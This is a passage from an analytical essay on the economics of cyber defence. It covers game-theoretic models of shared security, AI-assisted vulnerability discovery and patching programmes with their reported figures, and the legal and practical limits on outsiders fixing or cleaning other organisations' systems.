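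When failures spread weakly, dividing the network among a few owners makes little difference. With many owners, the race to divert the attacker dominates, and total welfare is worst when every target has a different owner. When failures spread easily, dividing the network among a moderate number of owners leads to serious underinvestment, but with 64 owners the outcome is close to the best achievable.

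This seems to happen because the two errors offset each other. An owner with a single target can always gain by pushing the attacker elsewhere, so it protects heavily, which happens to be what a network with strong contagion needs. An owner with sixteen targets gains less from this, because the attacker may go to another of its own targets or to a neighbour from which the failure spreads back, but it still ignores most of the damage to other owners. The central targets that most need protection can end up on the borders between owners, where no owner finds it worthwhile to protect them.

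So consolidating a fragmented network can make its defence worse before making it better, but the evidence for this is limited. The pattern appeared in all three kinds of artificial network. On portions of real power grids, however, overprotection was the main problem even when failures spread easily, and most levels of division were close to optimal.

None of these models includes a measure of compute. Protection is a probability that owners buy at a fixed price, and the attacker can strike only one target. Protection diverts an attack to another owner only if the attacker has to choose between them. If an AI attacker had enough compute to go after a thousand owners at once, its only reason to skip the well-protected ones would be that they might waste its time. If it struck all of them, each owner would face a loss of 100 and would be right to spend 18 on preventing it. Abundant attacking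 compute therefore weakens the case that divided owners overspend, but the damage they pass to one another remains a problem.

### When a gift helps the giver

The transferable share measures how much help owners *can* give. Kovenock and Roberson (2008), in *Coalitional Colonel Blotto Games with application to the economics of alliances*, study when giving help is in an owner's interest. In a Colonel Blotto game, two sides divide limited forces among several battlefields, and whichever side sends more to a battlefield wins it. In their version, two defenders with separate sets of battlefields face the same attacker, who divides its forces between them. Neither defender cares what happens to the other, but one can sometimes gain by giving the other part of its forces, because the gift makes the attacker move forces away from the giver and towards the recipient.

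*Forming Alliances in the Fog of War* (Hakobyan, Shah and Marden, 2026) gives the mathematics for a version in which each side has to stay within its budget only on average. If a defender has budget X and the attacker commits A against it, the defender keeps a share X/(2A) of what it defends when X is no larger than A, and 1 − A/(2X) otherwise. In the paper's example, the poorer defender has a budget of 0.4 and assets worth 12, the richer defender has a budget of 1.2 and assets worth 10, and the attacker has a budget of 1.

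Under these formulas, the attacker does best by sending about 0.76 against the poorer defender and 0.24 against the richer one. The poorer defender then keeps 3.2 of its 12, and the richer one keeps 9.0 of its 10. If the richer defender gives the poorer one 0.2, a sixth of its budget, the attacker cuts its force against the richer defender by more than a third, to 0.15. The poorer defender then keeps 4.2. The richer one keeps 9.2, because the smaller attack more than makes up for the strength it gave away.

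Such gifts don't always exist. For an attacker of intermediate strength, as in this example, one exists exactly when

(X₁ + X₂)/A > 2√(φ₂X₁/φ₁X₂)

where φ₁ and φ₂ are the values that the poorer and richer defenders protect, X₁ and X₂ are their budgets, and A is now the attacker's whole budget. In the example the left side is 1.6 and the right about 1.05. The help always flows from the defender with more resources relative to what it protects. Kovenock and Roberson suggest that this could explain American aid to the Soviet Union in the Second World War, which was worth $9–11 billion and apparently came with no expectation of repayment.

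This suggests that rich owners may have a selfish reason to help trailing-edge organisations, but only under demanding conditions. The attacker has to see the gift before dividing its forces, because a secret gift only weakens the giver. In the example, a gift that benefits both defenders exists as long as their estimate of the attacker's strength is within about 24%. The resource also has to be transferable, and the giver would lose by sending the 0.2 if less than about two-thirds of it reached the recipient in usable form. A budget in this model could represent compute more naturally than the protection probabilities in Lou and colleagues' work, but the model assumes that one owner's budget works just as well for another, which contradicts the fragmentation argument.

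Owners can also transfer the assets that need defending. In *Battlefield Transfers in Coalitional Blotto Games*, Shah and Marden (2023) let two allies exchange battlefields as well as budgets, and found that some exchange then benefits both in almost every case. A small firm does something similar when it hands its email to a stronger owner.

### Spending on the wrong defences

Owners may also spend a reasonable amount in the wrong places. Abdallah, Naghizadeh and colleagues study owners with different budgets who can spend money on each other's systems as well as their own (*Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs*, 2020). An attack graph maps the routes from an entry point to each valuable asset. The attacker takes the route most likely to succeed. The attacker's chance of getting past any link in a route falls exponentially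 with the owners' total spending on that link.

The owners in this model treat small chances as larger than they are and large chances as smaller, as people do in many experiments. Under a typical formula for this bias, with a fairly strong setting, they treat a 1% chance as 12% and a 90% chance as 72%. A biased owner overvalues the first bit of spending on each link, so it spreads money across links instead of concentrating it where every route has to pass. Abdallah and colleagues measure the combined loss from bias and independence with a *price of behavioural anarchy*, which compares the outcome with that of an unbiased central planner. An unbiased owner may do better when its neighbours are biased, presumably because some of their misdirected money protects links it relies on.

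Abdallah, Khalil and colleagues (2020), in *MORSHED*, tested for the bias with 145 students, who each had 24 units of defence to place on two small networks and received money if their asset survived. On a network with one critical link, 27% of them allocated their units as a rational defender would. On the other network, a rational defender would have put nothing on one of the links, and only 29% of the students did so. Their allocations improved a little over ten rounds. The experiment is evidence that people misplace their defences, but each student defended alone, so it doesn't show how owners with unequal budgets behave when they defend something together. A single owner of the whole network would also be prone to this mistake, but dividing ownership makes it worse if nobody can see or correct the overall allocation.

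### Liability, insurance and minimum standards

Policy can make owners count the losses they pass on to others. In the two-owner game, a fine of slightly more than 1 for being unprotected makes each owner protect even if the other doesn't. For ten owners on one network, the fine has to exceed 13.4. A subsidy of the same size would also work, but the government would have to pay it to everyone, whereas nobody pays the fine if it succeeds. The policy may not need to be permanent. Wharton Magazine's *At Risk* points out that once every apartment in a building has sprinklers, nobody has an incentive to remove them. In the game, once every owner is protected, none has an incentive to stop as long as protection costs less than 20.

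*Liability* would make an unprotected owner pay for intrusions that reach others through its systems. The owner would then buy protection at any price up to 35, the sum of the expected losses to itself and its partner. But it is hard to prove where a loss came from. Kunreuther and Heal note that after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988, investigators needed months of forensic work to identify the bag and where it had come from. Tracing an intrusion through a supplier would similarly require the supplier's telemetry, which a supplier facing a lawsuit has good reason to withhold.

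*Insurance* doesn't solve the problem if each owner has a different insurer. When one owner protects and the other doesn't, the first owner's insurer saves only 17 in expected claims, so it can't offer a discount that covers the 18 that protection costs. Kunreuther and Heal propose a single insurer for both owners, which could require protection and give each a discount of 20. Insurance can also make things worse if insured owners become careless and the insurer can't check.

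A *minimum standard* is the most direct solution when protection costs between 17 and 20, because each owner gains from the rule if it also binds the other. An industry association could achieve the same result by having its members refuse to do business with anyone who doesn't comply. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the airlines' association could have arranged baggage screening this way, and that the government had to require it because the association hadn't. This is a small piece of evidence that rules can succeed where voluntary coordination fails. The rest of their case for all these policies comes from the model, and they leave the question of why some organisations invest in security and others don't to future research.

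These policies address the risk that owners pass to their partners, but not the diversion of attackers to neighbours. An owner wouldn't be liable for being better protected than its neighbour, and where owners already overspend to divert attackers, fines for weak protection would add to the waste. If regulators can't tell which problem they have, it would make sense to start with measures that help neighbours in either case, such as limiting what a supplier's account can reach on a customer's network, or monitoring that attackers can't see from outside.

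## Defensive work that can be shared and work that must be done locally

The thousand-owner example used the same transferable share for all defensive work, but the share is high for fixing a program that many owners run and low for work inside one owner's systems. The fragmentation argument is therefore much weaker for the first kind of work than for the second.

### Which work one party can do for everyone

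How easily defensive work can be shared depends on how much it relies on facts about a particular owner's systems. The code of a common library is the same everywhere, so anyone with a copy can search it for flaws and write a fix. But each owner has its own machines, permissions and staff accounts, which outsiders usually can't see.

| Task | What others can do | What the owner still has to do |
|---|---|---|
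| Finding flaws in common software | Search the code once for all users | Nothing |
| Fixing those flaws | Write and test a patch | Check that it works with the owner's other systems |
| Installing patches | Make updates easy to apply | Find every affected machine and update it |
| Configuring systems | Publish safe default settings | Decide who and what needs access |
| Managing credentials | Build better login software | Issue, limit and cancel accounts |
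| Securing custom code | Supply scanning tools | Scan the code, judge the findings and rewrite it |
| Responding to an intrusion | Supply indicators of compromise and advice | Read the logs, cut machines off and restore them |

For the first two tasks, even a transferable share of 100% understates the benefit of sharing. In the thousand-owner example, a unit of compute sent to one victim was no longer available to anyone else, but a unit used to write a patch can protect all thousand owners because the patch can be reused. The optimists' case is strongest here, as long as defenders don't use their compute to find the same flaws repeatedly.

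Shared work helps most when it comes before release, because users then don't have to install a patch. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) mentions a bug in the SQLite database engine that human reviewers had missed. Google found it with AI early enough for it to be fixed before the faulty version was released. But many flaws are in software that people already run, and a patch for those has to reach every user.

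### One flaw from discovery to patch

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, the largest public trial so far of shared searching for software flaws. The project gave about 50 partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic was withholding from general release because it lacked safeguards against misuse. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* (2026). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report dated 22 May, says the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic had also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects.

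One of the open-source flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The model built an attack that would let a criminal forge certificates and make a fake bank website look genuine. Anthropic's staff or one of six outside security firms first reproduce a flaw like this, reassess its severity and check whether a fix already exists. They then write a report for the project's maintainers, who are often volunteers. The maintainers write, test and release a patch.

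wolfSSL's patch is out. The manufacturers that built the library into their products have to adopt the new version, and the owners of those products have to install it. Anthropic's count stops at the patch, so it gives no idea how many of the billions of devices are still vulnerable.

The totals for serious open-source flaws on 22 May show how the numbers fall along the way:

| Stage | Flaws rated high or critical |
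|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 include some that Anthropic sent unchecked because the maintainers preferred that. False alarms can't explain most of the fall, since nine in ten checked findings were real. The main constraint was people. Reviewers had checked 28% of the model's findings, and maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

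Anthropic offered two other explanations for the low number of patches. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time hadn't passed. Some maintainers had also probably fixed flaws without announcing it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called the data "fishy" and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details.

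Later figures suggest that time alone didn't clear the backlog. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), who works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, checked Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months after the launch. By then, Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, about a tenth of which had reached a maintainer. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421, and Garrity couldn't reconcile the two.

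On 22 May the dashboard showed 1,596 reported flaws of all severities and 97 patches (Openwall, 2026). By the time Garrity looked, the 90 days had run out, or very nearly, on all of those reports. Even if all 421 fixes were for flaws in that batch, about three-quarters of the batch had no recorded fix. Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings, which accounts for some of the gap, and other flaws may not have been urgent. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe.

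Garrity also found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. The number is small, but this is the kind of waste that the best-shot rule predicts, since a second party's effort adds nothing once the first has succeeded.

### When the finder owns the code

Mozilla had a very different experience with the same model. Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 flaws that Mozilla had found in an initial test of Mythos Preview, compared with 22 in Firefox 148 that it had found with an earlier model. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, reproduces Mozilla's announcement and calls the number extraordinary. Finding so many flaws in so short a time was new, but Mozilla said it hadn't seen any bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*.

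As a post on DEV Community points out, some of the 271 flaws are weaknesses in backup layers of defence that an attacker could not use alone, and Mozilla credited the model by name with only three entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Still, Mozilla fixed all 271 within a release or two, while open-source maintainers struggled with a few reports each. Mozilla owns the code, pays the engineers and decides when to release, so it didn't have to persuade anybody else to act.

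Companies fixing their own programs also moved quickly. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool called Claude Security, its business customers used a less capable model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes much of the difference from open-source patching to ownership, since these companies were repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The comparison is loose, because the customers chose to take part and Anthropic doesn't say how serious their flaws were. But it suggests that divided ownership slows even the work that is easiest to share, because whoever finds a flaw in a library lacks the maintainer's knowledge of what a change might break.

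A completed fix can be very valuable. In 2026, two days before the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw that researchers had found with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that five of the six teams that had entered with Firefox attacks then withdrew. They may have had other reasons, but if several were relying on that flaw, the one patch blocked all of their attacks.

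### From patch to installation

The best figures on installation come from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which covers more than 13,000 organisations. They concern flaws that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists because attackers are known to have used them, so owners have unusually good reasons to fix them. Yet owners fully fixed only 26%, down from 38% a year earlier, according to CyberScoop. They fixed another 58% on only some machines and left 16% unfixed, according to Blizine (2026). The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

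Security Point Break (2026) reports that owners fixed about 30% more instances of flaws before anyone exploited them, but the total number of instances rose 78%, from 296 million to 527 million, so the share fixed in time fell. The data end in October 2025 (CPO Magazine, 2026), so this decline began before Mythos Preview existed.

The breach at Equifax, the US credit agency, illustrates why installation is hard to do from outside. Murphy and Stone recount that on 6 March 2017 the Apache project announced a serious flaw in Struts, its free software for building web applications. The Department of Homeland Security warned Equifax, and the company told its staff and patched within days. But it missed one old application because its policy depended on employees knowing what software each system ran. Intruders got in on 13 May, went unnoticed for 76 days, and stole records on about 148 million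 Americans.

All the shared work had succeeded by then. Somebody had found the flaw, Apache had fixed it, and the government had warned the right company. More compute at Apache or Homeland Security wouldn't have found the forgotten server.

### Where extra compute stops helping

Adding the two-week average for producing a patch to the 43-day median for installing it gives about 57 days, though this is only a rough guide because the two figures cover different sets of flaws. If AI cut the two weeks to an hour, the total would fall by about a quarter. Halving the installation time instead would cut it by 38%. Once a patch exists, extra compute for finding and fixing that flaw doesn't protect an owner who hasn't installed the patch.

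Faster discovery can add to the exposure for a while. The average number of patches waiting to be installed equals their arrival rate multiplied by their average wait. According to IT Brew's *By the numbers*, the median number of flaws from CISA's catalogue that an organisation had to patch rose from 11 in 2024 to 16 in 2025. With waits of 32 days in 2024 and 43 days in 2025, about one such flaw was open at a typical moment in the first year and about two in the second. Both are underestimates because they treat medians as averages and ignore flaws that owners never fix.

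If the flow of urgent patches rose fivefold and installation took as long as before, about nine would be waiting to be installed at any time. To keep that number at two, the owner would have to install each patch within about nine days. Compute reduces this backlog if it helps the owner install patches faster, but increases it if it only finds more flaws.

Leaving a patch uninstalled is more dangerous than it used to be, because attackers can use the released patch to locate the flaw. Murphy and Stone expect AI to turn public descriptions of flaws into working attacks much faster, and to find similar flaws nearby when the fix's code is public. According to Cybersecurity Dive, attackers can already use AI to build exploits for new flaws within minutes. It also cites a March 2026 finding by the security firm Mandiant that patches arrived an average of seven days after exploits. When the exploit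 comes first, even owners who install the patch immediately are exposed until it is released.

Those late patches are also the best reason to keep searching, since a defender who finds a flaw first can remove the attacker's head start. Bobby Holley, Firefox's technology chief, says that defects are "finite" and that defenders can finally find them all. This seems plausible for an actively maintained browser, though new code brings new flaws. If Holley is right, the backlog is a temporary burden on the way to much safer software. Owners who can't install patches quickly will bear most of that burden.

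### Who pooled AI for defenders in 2026

Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defenders, has put more effort than Glasswing into the stage after discovery. The June announcement, *Daybreak* (2026), says the bottleneck has moved from finding vulnerabilities to patching them. It cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year. Sending a thousand bug reports to a team that small may not make its project any safer.

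In Patch the Planet, one part of Daybreak, OpenAI pays security researchers to check findings and prepare patches before the maintainers see them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page lists 858 findings in 41 projects, 263 patches and 143 patches that maintainers accepted. About one finding in six led to an accepted fix, compared with under 2% for Glasswing's open-source scans, even using the higher count of fixes. But Glasswing scanned far more projects and produced more fixes overall, so expert help seems to have raised the share of findings that were fixed while limiting the total number of fixes. Both sets of figures come from the companies themselves.

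OpenAI also says that its scanning tool, Codex Security, had covered more than 30,000 codebases by June. Human reviewers had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and automatic checks had classified another 500,000 or so as fixed. These numbers are much larger than those for open source, but a "finding" can be anything from a serious vulnerability to a minor weakness.

IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell project adapts security fixes for companies that run old versions of open-source packages because upgrading could break their applications. Its engineers rewrite each fix for the old version, test it and sign the result, so the customer only has to deploy it. Otherwise, every customer would have to adapt the fix itself or stay exposed. By September the project had fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates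 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (2026). It had a $5 billion investment and 20,000 engineers. IBM and Red Hat also send their fixes back to the original projects, according to ITPro's *IBM and Red Hat report hundreds of open source fixes*, so owners who aren't customers can benefit later.

The US government is trying to coordinate these efforts. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with other agencies within 30 days. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate scanning, validate flaws, and prioritise the repair and distribution of patches (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Companies take part voluntarily. The order also tells CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get defensive tools, including frontier models where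 appropriate.

The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, opened in July. The White House (2026) said the clearinghouse had already begun to take in and prioritise flaws, but gave no numbers. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive found experts divided about its value. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, thought removing duplicates and sending fixes to everyone affected would be valuable if the government did it well. But she said the centre handling the reports had too few analysts, and that a single store of unpatched flaws would be a "juicy target" for hackers. Pooling knowledge of flaws carries a risk that pooling patches doesn't, because an intruder who steals a list of unrepaired flaws can use it against everyone affected by them.

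On 27 August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published an open letter on the same problem (Coker, 2026, *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing*). The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, warns that AI-enabled attacks will become much more widespread within months. The signatories want AI companies to provide access, funding and training, governments to pay for defence where essential services can't afford it, and every organisation to treat its worst weaknesses almost as urgently as an incident in progress. They don't commit to an amount or a deadline. The letter recognises the limits of shared work by recommending other safeguards for systems whose owners can't patch them without interrupting essential services.

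A week later, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed $1 billion over six months, mainly to subsidise access for utilities, local governments, community banks and others with few security staff. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out that the commitment consists of credits, access and training rather than cash. OpenAI also announced a pilot with MS-ISAC, the ISAC for US state and local bodies, to give some of them guided training along with the models.

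| Effort | What its backers committed | What they have reported |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Early model access for about 50 partners | 202 or 421 open-source flaws fixed, and 271 in Firefox |
| OpenAI's open-source support | $17 million in credits and direct support | 143 patches accepted through Patch the Planet |
| Lightwell | $5 billion and 20,000 engineers | More than 400 flaws fixed in Java libraries |
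| Gold Eagle | A voluntary clearinghouse using existing federal resources | Reports received, with no count of fixes |
| August open letter | Principles and requests | No results of its own |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | $1 billion in subsidised access and support | No count of systems secured |

Nearly all the measured results are flaws fixed in code. None of the programmes has published how many owners installed the fixes, although a hospital's safety depends on installing them.

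### The organisations left behind

Murphy and Stone argue that debates about whether AI favours attack or defence overlook most companies. They draw on a 2019 model by Garfinkel and Dafoe in which both sides keep increasing their investment. At first this helps the attacker, because the defender is unlikely to have found the flaws the attacker finds. Eventually it helps the defender, because a fixed system has a limited number of flaws and the defender can remove them all. A leading-edge organisation such as Google might invest enough to reach that stage, but a trailing-edge organisation may never invest enough to benefit.

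Many organisations appear to neglect basic security measures. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Only 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year.

Many of these companies have so far avoided attack despite poor security because, according to Murphy and Stone, there are more vulnerable companies than skilled criminals to attack them. Suppose, hypothetically, that a break-in takes $5,000 of expert labour and a small firm would yield $2,000. The firm is safe from anyone after money, however bad its security. If AI lowers the cost to $500, the firm becomes a worthwhile target although nothing about it has changed. Murphy and Stone also expect AI to let less skilled people attack and to make attackers harder to identify, which would weaken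 the threat of prosecution.

They support this with surveys, past breaches and economic reasoning, but don't measure attacks on trailing-edge organisations. Their two main cases, Equifax and the WannaCry outbreak of 2017, predate modern AI, but the cases show that late patching was already enough to cause a disaster. Microsoft had released a patch two months before WannaCry struck hundreds of thousands of computers.

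Extra compute may also be too expensive to use everywhere. *Tipping the Scales*, a 2025 report by the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that the strongest AI capabilities increasingly depend on using more compute each time a model runs. If this continues, the report argues, defenders may be unable to afford the best models for everything they need to protect, while an attacker can still afford to use them to attack one part of it.

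Sharing reduces this cost, but unevenly. A company with 500 programs that each cost $1,000 to scan thoroughly would pay $500,000 to scan them all, while an attacker could scan five for $5,000. If 400 of the company's programs are common products with 10,000 users each, the users could split the cost, and the company would pay ten cents per program, or $40 in total. It would still have to pay $100,000 to scan the other 100 programs, which are its own. The CNAS argument therefore applies mainly to custom code and other local work. Owners can save money by using cheap models for most of this work and the best models only for the hardest problems, as the open letter recommends, but an attacker may then find flaws that the cheap models missed.

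### Whether AI agents can do the local work

An optimist would answer that local work requires local access but not necessarily local experts. An AI agent running inside an owner's network could list its machines, test each patch on a copy, install it, and undo the change if something broke. The agent's software would be the same everywhere, so one developer could improve it for all owners. Each owner would only need to give permission and supply enough compute to run it. Owners could then buy expert work, the scarcest part of defence, or receive it for free.

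Some evidence from 2026 supports this. The companies that patched 2,100 flaws with Claude Security were working on their own code, which is local work. Anthropic also says that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account. But a bank in Project Glasswing and a company with its own programmers are not trailing-edge organisations.

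Water utilities are a better test. After attacks on US water systems in 2026, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with model access and technical help. It says teams used this support to review code and settings, develop patches and confirm fixes while the water kept running. OpenAI doesn't say how many utilities took part or how long the repairs took. Because it also provided technical help, it's hard to tell how much the agents could have done without experts.

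In most of these deployments, people still approve the changes. OpenAI's June announcement says that humans decide which findings to investigate and which fixes to apply, and Lightwell's staff test AI-written patches before customers get them. This caution is sensible because a utility whose agent installs a bad update may cut off a town's water, while an attacker whose tool crashes a server can try another victim. CNAS argues more generally that unreliable AI handicaps defenders more than attackers, who care less about collateral damage. Until agents are reliable enough to act on their own, the hours of qualified staff will limit how much local work agents can do. Outside experts can supply some of those hours, but only with the owner's permission.

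Better software may not be enough either. An agent that kept a list of every program on Equifax's network would probably have found the forgotten server, and ordinary inventory tools might have too. Years before the breach, an audit had recommended such tools and automated patching, but Equifax hadn't implemented the recommendations. Murphy and Stone blame divided responsibilities and managers who treated security as one priority among many. If the agent were free, cost would no longer be an excuse, but somebody would still have to install it, give it access and accept the occasional outage.

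Verizon's next report, if it covers the months after October 2025, should be a better test of whether agents are taking over the local work than any count of flaws found. If they are, the median time to a full fix should fall below 43 days and the share fully fixed should rise above 26%, despite the larger number of patches. Improvement only among large technology companies would suggest that the tools work but aren't reaching the owners who need them most.

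## Acting inside another organisation's systems

A security company that notices a missing patch on a hospital's server can warn the hospital, but it usually can't install the patch itself. Accessing the server without permission is a crime in many countries, and the company might have to pay for anything it broke. It would also need a password and some idea of what else depends on the server.

### What the law prohibits

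In the United States, the main statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it commits a crime. Causing damage and loss through such access is a further offence, even if the damage was accidental. The owner can also sue, usually if the loss is at least $5,000. Since 2022, Justice Department policy has been not to charge people for good-faith security research, but the policy doesn't protect researchers from lawsuits.

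The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 similarly treats access as unauthorised, even if the motive is good, when a person neither controls access to the computer nor has consent from somebody who does. Knowingly gaining such access carries up to two years in prison. An unauthorised act that is meant to impair a computer, or recklessly risks doing so, carries up to ten years.

Many owners lawfully monitor traffic on their own networks and block whatever looks malicious, according to Lawfare. But they generally can't pursue an attacker onto other people's machines. Stener's *Delegating Hacking Back* explains that the CFAA bars this kind of self-help, so American victims must rely on under-resourced law enforcement agencies.

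Scanning is less clear-cut. Anyone can connect to a public website and see which software version it reports, and researchers do this on a large scale. Testing whether a flaw can be exploited goes further, and the more a test resembles an attack, the greater the legal risk.

Liability discourages outsiders even when their help would do far more good than harm. Suppose an urgent patch, installed by a firm on 100,000 strangers' machines, would prevent criminals from breaking into 2,000 of them but crash 100. (These numbers are invented.) The owners of the crashed machines could sue, while the owners spared a break-in would probably never know that the firm had helped them.

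Changing the law wouldn't solve the practical problems. Installing software usually takes an administrator's account, and doing it safely takes local knowledge. An outsider may not know that a server runs a laboratory's blood analysers, or that the staff can restart it only on Sundays.

### Consent, warrants and seizures

The simplest lawful exception is consent. The owner decides which systems the outsider may touch, what it may do there and for how long, and then creates accounts with matching permissions. Clients of managed security providers agree to this by contract before an attack. An owner that waits until an attack has begun must find someone with the authority to agree, and that may be outside working hours.

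A government can sometimes act without the owner's consent. The CFAA exempts lawfully authorised law enforcement work, and since 2016 a single US judge has been able to approve remote searches of hacked computers in five or more judicial districts. Investigators identify the infected machines, develop a command that removes the malware, and ask the judge for a warrant. They then send the command and try to notify the owners.

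In 2021, the FBI acted inside other organisations' servers running Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email program. Hackers had exploited flaws in Exchange to install *web shells*, small scripts that let them control a server remotely. Microsoft announced the attacks on 2 March. According to the Justice Department (2021), many owners then removed the web shells from thousands of computers, but hundreds remained at the end of March. On 13 April, the FBI removed the remaining web shells that belonged to one early hacking group.

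The FBI sent a command through each web shell, the back door the hackers had installed, that made the server delete the shell. It therefore didn't need the owner's password. But the FBI didn't patch the servers or look for other malware, so a server could still have the original flaw, or another group could still have access to it.

Later operations against Russian military intelligence involved routers in homes and small offices. In January 2024, the FBI cut the Russians off from a network of hundreds of routers, according to the Justice Department (2024). BleepingComputer pointed out that owners could undo this temporary fix with a factory reset, which would leave the router open to reinfection unless they also changed the password.

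In a second operation, announced in April 2026, the FBI sent commands to TP-Link routers that the Russians had reconfigured to send some internet traffic through their own servers, where they collected passwords. The Justice Department said the FBI tested the commands extensively on the affected models, then restored the settings and closed the route the hackers had used. The routers were in more than 23 states. The department didn't say how many there were, but iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* reported that there were thousands and that the owners didn't know beforehand.

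Courts can also authorise the seizure of attackers' infrastructure without touching the victims' machines. Infected computers often contact particular domain names for instructions. A judge can order the company that administers those names to transfer them, and the new holder can direct the traffic to a harmless server, a technique called *sinkholing*. Governments do this with criminal warrants, and Microsoft has done it through civil lawsuits since 2010.

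On 31 August 2026, US authorities, European police and the security firm CrowdStrike used sinkholing to end the operator's control of Sality, a network of as many as a million infected computers at its peak, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). The operation left the malware on the machines. They now contact CrowdStrike's computers, as TechCentral.ie's *International effort shuts down long-running Sality botnet* explains. Shadowserver, a nonprofit, uses the resulting records to help internet providers and national agencies find the infected machines' owners.

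Attackers can also rebuild after a seizure. In September 2024, the US took down a network of more than 200,000 devices that Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese government contractor, had infected. In March 2026, the company was running a tool for breaking into networks through deceptive emails. The FBI seized seven of its domains that autumn, according to Help Net Security's *FBI disrupts Flax Typhoon hacking tools used in global cyberattacks* (2026).

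The Gootloader operation of November 2026 combined seizure with cleaning. Gootloader's operators infected computers, partly through hacked WordPress sites, and sold access to ransomware gangs. The Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) reports at least 25,000 infected computers since 2018 and about $28.8 million in losses from ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims. The authorities removed the malware from just over 100 servers. These were a small fraction of the infections, but they were worth cleaning first because they helped to infect other people's machines.

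| Operation | What it reached | Time taken | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange, 2021 | Hundreds of servers | 42 days after Microsoft's announcement | Missing patches and any other malware |
| TP-Link routers, 2026 | Routers in more than 23 states | About two years after the attacks began, or more | Old firmware and unsupported models |
| Sality, 2026 | A network with up to a million machines at its peak | 23 years after it appeared | The malware on each machine |
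| Gootloader, 2026 | More than 100 servers, plus seized domains | Eight years after it appeared | Malware on other infected computers |

These operations were feasible because the same action worked on many machines. The FBI needed to understand one group's web shells or a few models of router, but it needed to know almost nothing about the owners.

### Warning the owners

Outsiders who can't fix a machine can still tell its owner about the problem. Researchers have run controlled experiments to see how often these warnings lead to fixes, mostly by scanning the internet for a flaw, warning a random selection of owners and then scanning again.

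In *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues notified thousands of contacts about three problems: industrial control systems exposed to the internet, missing firewall rules, and servers that attackers could use to amplify floods of traffic. They sent some messages directly to the network's registered contact and others to national computer emergency teams, and sent none to a control group. Detailed emails sent directly worked best. After two weeks, contacts who received them were 2.4 times as likely as the control group to have fixed at least one machine with missing firewall rules, and three times as likely to have fixed at least one exposed industrial system.

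Even so, at most 18% of the contacts in any group had acted, and many of those had fixed only some of their machines. Most of the effect came in the first few days, and a second message a month later achieved nothing. The messages made no measurable difference for the traffic amplifiers. Warnings sent through the US government's emergency team worked no better than sending none, possibly because the team never passed them on.

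Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, in *Hey, You Have a Problem*, ran a larger experiment in the same year on over 44,000 vulnerable websites. They divided the sites into five equal groups, kept one as a control and warned the other four, each through a different channel: standard email addresses, the domain's registered contact, the hosting provider, or intermediaries such as national emergency teams. Most of the sites had known flaws in WordPress. After a month, 25.8% of the notified WordPress sites were no longer vulnerable. The control group reached 23.3%, largely because owners had installed routine updates. Among a smaller set of popular sites with previously unknown flaws, 12.6% of the notified sites and 2.2% of the control group were no longer vulnerable.

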